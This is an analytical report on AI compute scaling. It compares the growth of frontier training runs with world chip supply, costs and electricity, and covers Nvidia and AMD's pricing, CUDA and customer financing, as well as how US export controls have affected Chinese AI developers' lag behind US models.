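| 2.5% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

If the largest training run used 2.5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, the largest run would need 10% of them by the end of 2027, 50% by spring 2030 and all of them by spring 2031.

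Halving the starting share postpones each date by only one year, so an error in the 2.5% matters less than an error in the growth rates. If the stock kept growing at Emberson's 3.3-fold rate, the share would rise about 1.5-fold a year and would take 7.2 years, instead of 4.3, to go from 2.5% to 50%. The growth rate for training is the less certain of the two, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the size of their runs and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025.

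### How training outgrew supply

Bigger computers cannot account for all the growth in training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones grew about 2.5-fold a year, with 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. That matches the recent growth in chip sales but leaves another factor of two in the yearly growth in training to explain.

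Longer training runs account for part of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year and attributes a third of the growth since 2020 to this, although on a logarithmic scale 1.4-fold a year would account for only about a fifth. Developers have also trained across several clusters at once, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

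A longer run does more computation without taking a larger share of the world's chips at any moment, so it delays the dates in the table. But a developer who trains for a year ends up with a model that uses year-old methods, and a rival who starts later on newer chips may overtake them. Reports suggest that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Stretching them to a full year would multiply their computing power by six. That would let training keep growing faster than chip supply for about two and a half more years, but it could not be repeated.

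The 2.5-fold figure already includes improvements in chip performance, so better chips do not close the gap. They increase the world's total computing power as well as the computing power available for the largest training run, and they raise a frontier developer's share of the total only if it gets them before others do.

### How much one company can use

A training run can use only the computing power its developer can obtain, so its share of all the AI computing power in operation will stop growing well below 100%. Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100. The last column below gives each developer's figure as a share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation.

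| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the world's operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

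The estimate of 16 million running chips is based on an assumed delay of about three months between delivery and use. With a six-month delay, only 12 million would have been running, and the five developers together would have used about half of them rather than 38%.

At a 2.5% share, the largest run would have used about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Over two months at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4, so that share looks reasonable. Such a run would have used 23% of OpenAI's chips. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year while its largest run grew fivefold a year, the run would use half of the company's chips by the middle of 2029. If OpenAI's capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, the run would reach half in just over a year.

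Half of a company's computing power is already a high upper limit for a training run, because serving users took roughly half of OpenAI's in 2025. In 2024, experiments also took more of OpenAI's research computing than final training runs did.

Demand from users is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate text with a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens AI services process is growing about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. But hourly GPU rental prices, which rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. A developer that moves chips from serving users to training now gives up revenue it needs to pay for the chips. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expected developers to keep splitting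 their computing power fairly evenly between the two, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an equally good answer.

So far, the leading companies have expanded training faster than chip supply by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In the dataset for Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

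Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates how long the leading companies can expand faster than the world's chip supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's capacity triples, they will hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If four or five companies grow at that pace, they will reach the limit sooner. After that, the leaders can grow only as fast as total chip production.

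### Projections to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade if developers invested hundreds of billions of dollars. *AI in 2030* extrapolates the existing trend to 10²⁹ FLOP, which it describes as 1,000 times the computing power of the largest models then available.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give two conflicting figures for the growth of training runs. In their summary of the evidence, training runs grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. Later in the same chapter, they write that growth of 5 times a year would give about 3,000-fold. Fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures may be based on different starting dates.

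Comparing the projections with chip supply can distinguish between them. The table uses Grok 4 as the baseline for the 125-fold and 3,000-fold figures. It assumes two-month training runs at 30% utilisation and a world chip stock that grows 2.5-fold a year, from 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 625 million at the end of 2029.

| Projection | Largest run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the world's stock, end of 2029 |
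|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 125-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ | 41 million | 7% |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 10²⁹ | 65 million | 10% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 130 million | 21% |
| Bengio and colleagues, 3,000-fold | 1.5 × 10³⁰ | 980 million | 156% |

The 3,000-fold run would need more AI chips than will exist in the world at the end of 2029, and more than 60% of those that will exist a year later. The other three runs are possible, though the 2024 projection would use a fifth of all chips for a single model. They also need much slower growth than the headline trend of fivefold a year. Training compute would have to grow about 3.2-fold a year to get from Grok 4 in mid-2025 to 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030.

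Bengio and colleagues take their data on training compute from Epoch AI, so their agreement with Epoch AI that growth can continue to 2030 adds little confidence.

### Who pays

Training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Bengio and colleagues estimate that computing costs about $500 million for a current frontier run and will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation. Four more years of 3.5-fold annual growth from $500 million would bring the cost to about $75 billion. At the 2.5-fold rate that Epoch AI used in *AI in 2030*, it would be about $20 billion.

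The leading developers' income has nearly kept pace. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that triples its spending in a year while price-performance improves by 49% gets about 4.5 times as much computing power, if suppliers can provide it.

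Capital spending by the cloud companies that buy most of the chips has been rising about 70% a year. With computing power per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year, that would increase supply about 2.5-fold a year, the same as the growth in chip sales. For supply to grow fivefold a year, these companies would have to raise spending about 3.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can draw no more training compute from the existing stock of chips, growing that compute 4 times a year would require total AI investment to more than double annually. It is hard to imagine investment growing that fast for long, because spending is already so high. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending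 of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow, raise capital or draw down savings. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of what the world economy produces today. Investors would pay that only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

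Even 2.5-fold growth is expensive. With spending rising 70% a year, the industry would have to invest close to $3 trillion in 2029 for the world's stock of AI chips to reach 625 million H100-equivalents.

### Electricity and sites

*AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs will draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030, which is more than all but the largest power plants produce. That figure depends on chips becoming more efficient. At Rubin's 16-bit efficiency, the 65 million H100-equivalents needed for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 29 gigawatts. Three more years of 40% annual gains would cut this to 11 gigawatts, but at the 12% a year achieved in 16-bit arithmetic between the H100 and Rubin, the run would still need about 21 gigawatts. Developers could reduce the power needed by training more in 8-bit formats.

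OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it succeeds, its whole fleet would draw about as much power as the largest training run of 2030 on the optimistic assumption. No single site is close to that. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

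According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be only about 2.2-fold a year, though another site may overtake both. A training run that needs 130 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 would fill two of the largest sites if their capacity grows at the faster rate, and seven or eight at the slower rate. Developers would have to split the run across sites, as some already do.

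Gigawatt sites take about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI measures this from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, starting when construction begins. The figure excludes the time developers spend beforehand finding land, obtaining permits and applying for a grid connection, as well as projects that never start because a council refuses permission or residents vote against them. These objections are local, so a developer can move to another county or state. It can also generate its own power from gas or from solar panels and batteries. But moving takes time, and a site meant for a training run in early 2030 has to be under construction by the end of 2027.

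The world has enough electricity for AI data centres. Epoch AI expects them to use about 1.2% of it in 2030 on current trends, or 2.4% if their consumption doubles every year.

### Which limit comes first

In its 2024 projection and in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI examined what is technically possible. It found no shortage of chips, data or power that would clearly stop growth before 2030, and named investors' willingness to pay as the main uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that companies may cut spending if revenue disappoints, and they include OECD scenarios that range from a halt in progress to an acceleration.

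By May 2026 Epoch AI expected total chip production to prevent the leading developers from keeping up their present pace for more than a few years. Chips are the limit in the short run because suppliers have already settled most of next year's output of memory, packaging and wafers. Further out, the limit is the money to build more chips, since production in 2029 will depend on how much companies commit now.

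Others see electricity as the main limit. A Stanford course website lists growth of 45% a year in chip production and 15% in energy capacity, and concludes that energy limits the growth of all computing power to 15%. That does not follow, because chips do more work per watt each year and data centres can take a larger share of the existing electricity supply. It also conflicts with the 2.6-fold growth in installed computing power over the latest year. Vlad Galabov, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, blamed power, grid connections, memory and chip factories without ranking them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). That fits conditions in 2026, when a company may have chips but no powered building in one place, and a powered building but no chips in another.

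If the largest run's share of chip supply stopped rising, training compute would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Even if companies then froze their spending on chips, each year's purchases would still be 49% more powerful than the last. Ignoring retired chips, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year of the freeze and 1.7-fold in the second, then slow toward 1.5-fold a year.

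## How Nvidia, AMD and other chip designers influence the pace of AI

Chip designers can do little about next year's supply of memory and wafers, because suppliers have already committed most of it. But designers decide how much computing power each wafer yields, when a new design goes on sale, its price, who gets it first and how hard it is to switch to a competitor. Nvidia's decisions matter most, because it sells most of the computing power.

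### Release dates and the Kyber rack

Nvidia aims to release a new design every year. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the Rubin design in January 2026, and the first complete racks shipped in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Exame's *Nvidia mais que dobra receita de data centers* (2026). Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion that quarter, which Nvidia calls the fastest start in its history. That was less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

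A new generation of chips also adds to the world's stock slowly. Nvidia's Ian Buck said at the start of December that the company was making more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. Those racks hold at least 72,000 chips, equivalent to about 290,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 40 million H100-equivalents, a month of Rubin production adds less than 1% to it.

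AMD is a few months behind Nvidia. In July it said that its Helios racks were in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online in the fourth quarter and to add them faster through 2027. Anthropic is due to start deploying its first gigawatt of Helios racks in the first half of 2027.

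How much a late release would delay the supply of computing power depends on the number format developers use. With the same amount of scarce HBM, Rubin does about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a GB300 and 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. If half of the chips sold in a year were Rubins and the rest GB300s, the total computing power sold would be about 1.4 times what GB300s alone would provide in 16-bit, and 2.25 times in 8-bit. Chip sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a year without Rubin would set supply back by about four months for developers who train in 16-bit and by more than ten months for those who can use 8-bit.

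Rubin Ultra, the next design, is due in 2027. Nvidia meant to put it in Kyber, a new rack that links 144 of the chips so that they work as one computer. On 5 July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. The obstacle was the midplane, a circuit board that connects the rack's components and that suppliers struggled to make without defects. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* lists the report's other claims:

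- Nvidia had dropped its fallback, two existing racks placed back to back, because cloud companies disliked the layout and the work of running it.
- It had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and kept only a two-die version with about half the performance.
- Optical links for joining many chips into one large system would not arrive until Feynman, the generation after Rubin Ultra.

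Nvidia told Bloomberg that its "road map is intact", according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*. Suppliers in Taiwan expected the rumored Kyber delay to have little effect on the roadmap or on Nvidia's dominance (Tu, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, 2026). In August, Bank of America's analysts still priced a Kyber rack at $41.6 million, while the Russian article *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) called the rack's fate unclear. In November, Nvidia again said that its roadmap was on track. Neither statement gives a date for Kyber, so both could be true even if the rack ships in 2028. The "Kyber Galaxy" that Nvidia announced at the end of November doesn't show whether the Kyber rack is delayed, because it is a smaller version of the current Rubin rack, built to run in orbit (The Straits Times, *Nvidia debuts space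 supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

The many news stories about the delay all come from one SemiAnalysis thread, so they count as one source. But SemiAnalysis named a specific part and fault, while Nvidia answered only in general terms. TrendForce reported in August that Nvidia had cut the memory planned for Rubin Ultra. That cut is also consistent with a smaller chip, though TrendForce attributed it to the memory shortage.

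Even if every detail is right, the delay would barely reduce the world's computing power. The four-die Rubin Ultra would have been no faster per die than Rubin, so each wafer would provide about the same computing power in either package. Nvidia also planned to make up the shortfall by selling more racks of the current Rubin design. The loss is in the number of compute dies joined by fast connections, which is 144 in a current rack and would have been 576 in Kyber. Developers who serve very large models at high speed would be affected most, and they could turn to Google or AMD for larger systems.

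### What Nvidia charges and who gets chips first

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the October quarter. Margin and price are related as follows:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)**

Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8% means customers pay about four times what its products cost to make. The company expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter, with prices at about 3.5 times cost, because it is filling orders at prices agreed before its own costs rose. It calls that the low point and plans new prices for the financial year that begins at the end of January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

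A price cut by Nvidia would not increase the number of chips in the short run, because Nvidia already sells everything its suppliers can make. It would only save buyers money, in theory giving them four times as much computing power per dollar if Nvidia sold at cost. The effect over several years is harder to predict. Lower prices would let AI developers order more chips, but they would also reduce the profits that back Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to suppliers, which pay for new factories.

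Google's advantage from making its own chips comes mostly from avoiding this margin. Epoch AI's figures, which give the TPU v6e 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, compare Google's costs with the prices Nvidia's customers pay. If Nvidia earns its average margin on the GB300, the chip costs Nvidia about a quarter of what customers pay for it. The GB300 would then cost less to make, relative to its performance, than the older TPU. Part of the apparent value for money of Amazon's Trainium also comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

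Prices do not balance supply and demand for these chips, so buyers who ordered earlier get them first. eTeknix reported that the long waits for Blackwell chips apply only to new orders and that Nvidia's partners are delivering earlier ones as normal. For Rubin, eight cloud companies were first in line, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. A start-up without an earlier order has to rent from a company that has one, and rents have risen. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, were paying up to twice their original rate. Rents for the B300 were more than 60% higher than when it launched.

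Kress also said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May. For rents to rise while token prices fall, either each chip must produce many more tokens an hour or the companies that sell tokens must accept thinner margins. Nvidia benefits when investors believe that its old chips hold their value. In December, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* reported that rental prices were falling in some regions.

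The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, an increase of 195%. Nvidia has a reason to encourage the shift toward these smaller buyers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips and most of the smaller buyers do not.

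### How CUDA keeps customers

Nvidia released CUDA, its GPU software, in 2007. CUDA is free but officially supports only Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia makes its money by selling those. Programmers have since written a vast number of kernels, libraries and debugging tools for CUDA. A company that switches to AMD has to replace the ones it uses, test the result and retrain its engineers.

AMD needed 26 days to bring DeepSeek V4 up to a competitive speed on its chips. If customers move on to a newer model after six months, that delay takes up a seventh of V4's useful life. A buyer who expects such delays will want a discount on AMD's chips even when the hardware is just as good.

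AMD now relies on its largest customers to help close the gap. OpenAI is adapting its models to the MI455X with Triton, a language it developed for writing GPU kernels that can run on more than one maker's chips. Engineers at Anthropic and AMD will use Claude models to tune kernels and speed up work on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. IT-Online's *AMD launches full-stack compute for agentic AI* (2026) describes both projects and reports AMD's claim that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the leading rival.

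A difference of that size justifies a lot of engineering if the buyer is big enough. Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Helios, according to SVDaily's *Anthropic to Deploy 2 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026). If each chip, with its share of processors, networking and cooling, draws 2.5 kilowatts, 2 gigawatts would run about 800,000 chips in 11,000 racks. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a rack at $5–5.5 million, so the whole order would cost about $58 billion. If AMD's claim held in full, the same output from its rival's chips would cost about $17 billion more, enough to pay thousands of kernel engineers for years. A company that rents a few hundred GPUs would save a few million dollars at most and could easily spend more than that on switching.

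CUDA makes it much harder for small and medium-sized customers to leave Nvidia than for OpenAI or Anthropic. Coding agents may make switching easier for these smaller customers if they become good enough at writing kernels that the work no longer takes a specialist team. Nvidia is giving customers other reasons to stay, including free models tuned for its hardware. Its Nemotron 4 Super, due in 2027, has partners such as Mistral and Perplexity, and Tom's Hardware noted that CUDA would stay at the centre of the market if such models succeed.

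### Financing the customers

Nvidia and AMD also lend their financial strength to companies that want their chips. These were the main arrangements in late 2026:

| Seller | Customer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | SB Energy, whose Ohio data centre OpenAI will lease for 20 years | Guarantees of up to $105 billion, which take effect one building at a time |
| Nvidia | Various others | Further guarantees of up to $13 billion |
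| Nvidia | Smaller cloud companies | $32 billion of agreements under which Nvidia sells the hardware and takes a share of rental income above a guaranteed minimum |
| AMD | OpenAI | An option on about 10% of AMD's shares |
| AMD | Anthropic | A commitment to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic at a later date |

In July Nvidia added a programme that gives start-ups computing power in return for a share of their future revenue. Sharon AI and Firmus Technologies were the first to join, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Swings In Premarket*.

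Critics call such deals circular because a chip maker's money or credit comes back to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 in a customer that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia books $100 of revenue, spends about $25 making the chips and ends up owning a $100 stake. If the customer later fails, Nvidia has lost only $25 in cash, so its high margins let it afford deals that a low-margin competitor cannot. In a shortage, though, another buyer would have paid $100 for the same chips. Nvidia gives up that cash to gain a customer who might otherwise have bought nothing or bought from Google.

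Circular deals are too small to account for Nvidia's present sales. The $32 billion of cloud agreements equals about 7% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the October quarter's rate, and the agreements depend on customers who still have to secure financing. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October. More than half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which have paid for their chips mainly out of their own profits. AMD's $5 billion would cover less than a tenth of Anthropic's Helios order, on the estimate above.

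If AI revenue disappointed, lenders would call on the guarantees, and Nvidia would face payments of up to $118 billion, slightly more than its latest quarterly revenue, while its sales were also falling. High rents are only partly reassuring, because some of the companies paying them depend on money from the chip makers and their investors.

This financing speeds up construction while the boom lasts. OpenAI would find it harder to lease a campus of that size if SB Energy's lenders had to rely on OpenAI's credit alone. Investors may now replace part of Nvidia's support. Kress said that other capital was becoming available and that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" further commitments and guarantees.

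### The hardware lottery

Designers also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its competitors. Ideas that suit the hardware poorly look like failures, and researchers drop them.

Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer designed in 1837. Workshops of the time could not make its parts precisely enough, and nobody built a comparable machine for about a century. In the example closest to AI, neural networks, researchers had worked out the main training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s and trained convolutional networks, which recognise images, by 1989. But ordinary processors multiplied matrices too slowly for researchers to see what large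 networks could do, and much of the field preferred symbolic programs, which ran well on those processors. The breakthrough came around 2012, when researchers used graphics chips (GPUs) that Nvidia had designed for video games. Google had used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and Hooker reports that another team did the same a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs.

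The transformer may also owe some of its success to how well it suits GPUs. Earlier language models, called recurrent networks, read text one token at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gave this as a reason to drop recurrence. The paper's largest model trained in three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Nobody knows how well recurrent networks would have done with ten years of chips built to suit them.

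Dettmers argues that the transformer won because it is close to the most efficient design that physics allows. The transformer's success on GPUs doesn't show whether he or Hooker is right, since it is what either view would lead us to expect. A better test would be whether an unfamiliar design could do well on unfamiliar hardware, but few researchers have the money to build both. Even modest departures from the usual design can run slowly until someone optimizes the software for them. AMD spent weeks making the new parts of DeepSeek's V4 run fast on its chips because DeepSeek is well known. If a small university group had proposed the same parts, its tests on AMD hardware would have made them look hopeless.

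AI developers also influence chip designers. Nvidia added matrix units after neural networks had proved successful, and built faster 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic after researchers had shown that models still work well at such low precision. Its 72-chip racks suit mixture-of-experts models, which most leading developers now use. This exchange mainly benefits companies big enough to influence a designer's plans years ahead, and it improves the methods those companies already use.

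### How much rivals weaken Nvidia

Epoch AI's estimates of the components that each designer used in 2025 show how far ahead Nvidia was. Subtracting Nvidia and AMD from the four-company totals leaves Google and Amazon's combined share:

| Designer | Share of CoWoS packaging, 2025 | Share of HBM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google and Amazon together | about 19% | about 14% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |

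Google has probably gained since then. Its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to about 2 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia shipped a quarter of the 8.2 million GPUs that Fubon forecast for the year, and they averaged the speed of a GB300, its shipments that quarter came to about 5 million H100-equivalents. Google's share of the two companies' output would then be a little over a quarter. This estimate is rough and probably overstates Google's share, because Nvidia was already shipping its faster Rubin chips.

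Tomasz Tunguz of the venture firm Theory Ventures called Google's TPU business "monstrous" in an interview with Observer. Sales of TPU systems helped Google Cloud's revenue grow 103% in a year. Even so, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are all using Nvidia's Rubin. Tunguz asked whether it is healthy for Nvidia to sell so much to companies that are developing competing chips. In November, an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against such chips, and she largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

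Competitors do not yet seem to be a serious threat to Nvidia, which plans to revise its prices in 2027 to recover its higher costs rather than cut them. But rival chips let the biggest buyers bargain with Nvidia or work around a late product such as Kyber. Anthropic ran some of its work on AMD's MI355X before it ordered Helios, and its compute chief, Tom Brown, said that using a range of hardware lets the company match each workload to the right chip. OpenAI's option on AMD shares gives it a financial interest in AMD's success.

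Competition among chip designers adds little to the total supply, because they all depend on the same three memory makers. It also does little to change the direction of research, because TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators are all built to multiply matrices, like Nvidia's chips. An idea that runs badly on Nvidia's chips will usually run badly on the others.

### AI tools in chip design

AI can speed up parts of chip design. Google's engineers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a reinforcement learning system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes people months, and Google used the method on its TPUs. Other researchers dispute how much better the layouts are than those from older software. Language models now help with other tasks too, such as writing kernels and the code that describes circuits, and AMD plans to use Claude across its engineering and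 product teams.

Faster design could bring forward chips that do more arithmetic per wafer and per stack of memory, which would help while both are scarce. It does not speed up factories or the building of new ones. If Nvidia finished its next design six months early, production would still have to wait for the same wafers and memory that its Rubin chips use. Nvidia is trying to shorten the delays after manufacture. It plans to sell groups of seven Rubin racks that arrive wired and tested, and says that installing them at a prepared site will take 14 days, down from about six months.

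## What restricted chip access has done to Chinese AI developers

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which accelerators Nvidia and AMD can sell in China. Chinese AI companies have skilled researchers, money and spare electricity, so their experience is the closest thing to an experiment on how much a chip shortage slows progress. The results are hard to interpret because the rules kept changing and Chinese developers found ways around each version.

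### The rules and the gaps in them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 in China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which stayed just within the limits. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. BIS extended the rules to cover the H800 a year after the first rules. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of the House of Representatives that Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products in China in the meantime.

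Nvidia then designed the slower H20. In December 2024 BIS banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The ban mainly hurts Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, since Nvidia's chips come with memory attached. In April 2025 BIS required licences for the H20 too, but the White House relented within months, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. President Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, but Beijing blocked it at the border to protect China's own chip industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

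Renting chips abroad was the widest gap in the export controls. The law firm Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule forbade exports to other countries "for" a company with Chinese headquarters, but did not expressly mention renting chips to such a company. Data centres full of Nvidia hardware were then built in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to take the trained models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025).

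A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Operators already providing that much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* identifies two gaps in the rule: it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing that only ranks or recommends content. A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast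 Asia*.

### How many months behind

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The simplest way to measure the lag is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145.1. OpenAI had released o4-mini (144.9) and o3 (146.8) that April, so Moonshot was about seven months behind.

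The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It then fits a trend line to the best models of each country and compares the dates. On CAISI's scale, abilities translate into odds like this:

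**ratio of two models' odds of solving a task = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)**

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 70% of the time, the scores imply that V4 Pro would solve it about 14% of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. It scored close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, such as a set of graduate science questions where V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, so the private ones deserve more weight.

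Other estimates of the lag vary with the models and tests used. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, another Beijing company, also known as Zhipu. NDTV reported figures from the UK's AI Security Institute. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's figures, which are based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. The leading open models are mostly Chinese.

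| Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open models, most of 2025 | 6–10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| Mozilla | Best open and best closed models, September 2026 | 4.4 |
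| Barry | GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks, 2026 | 6–7 |

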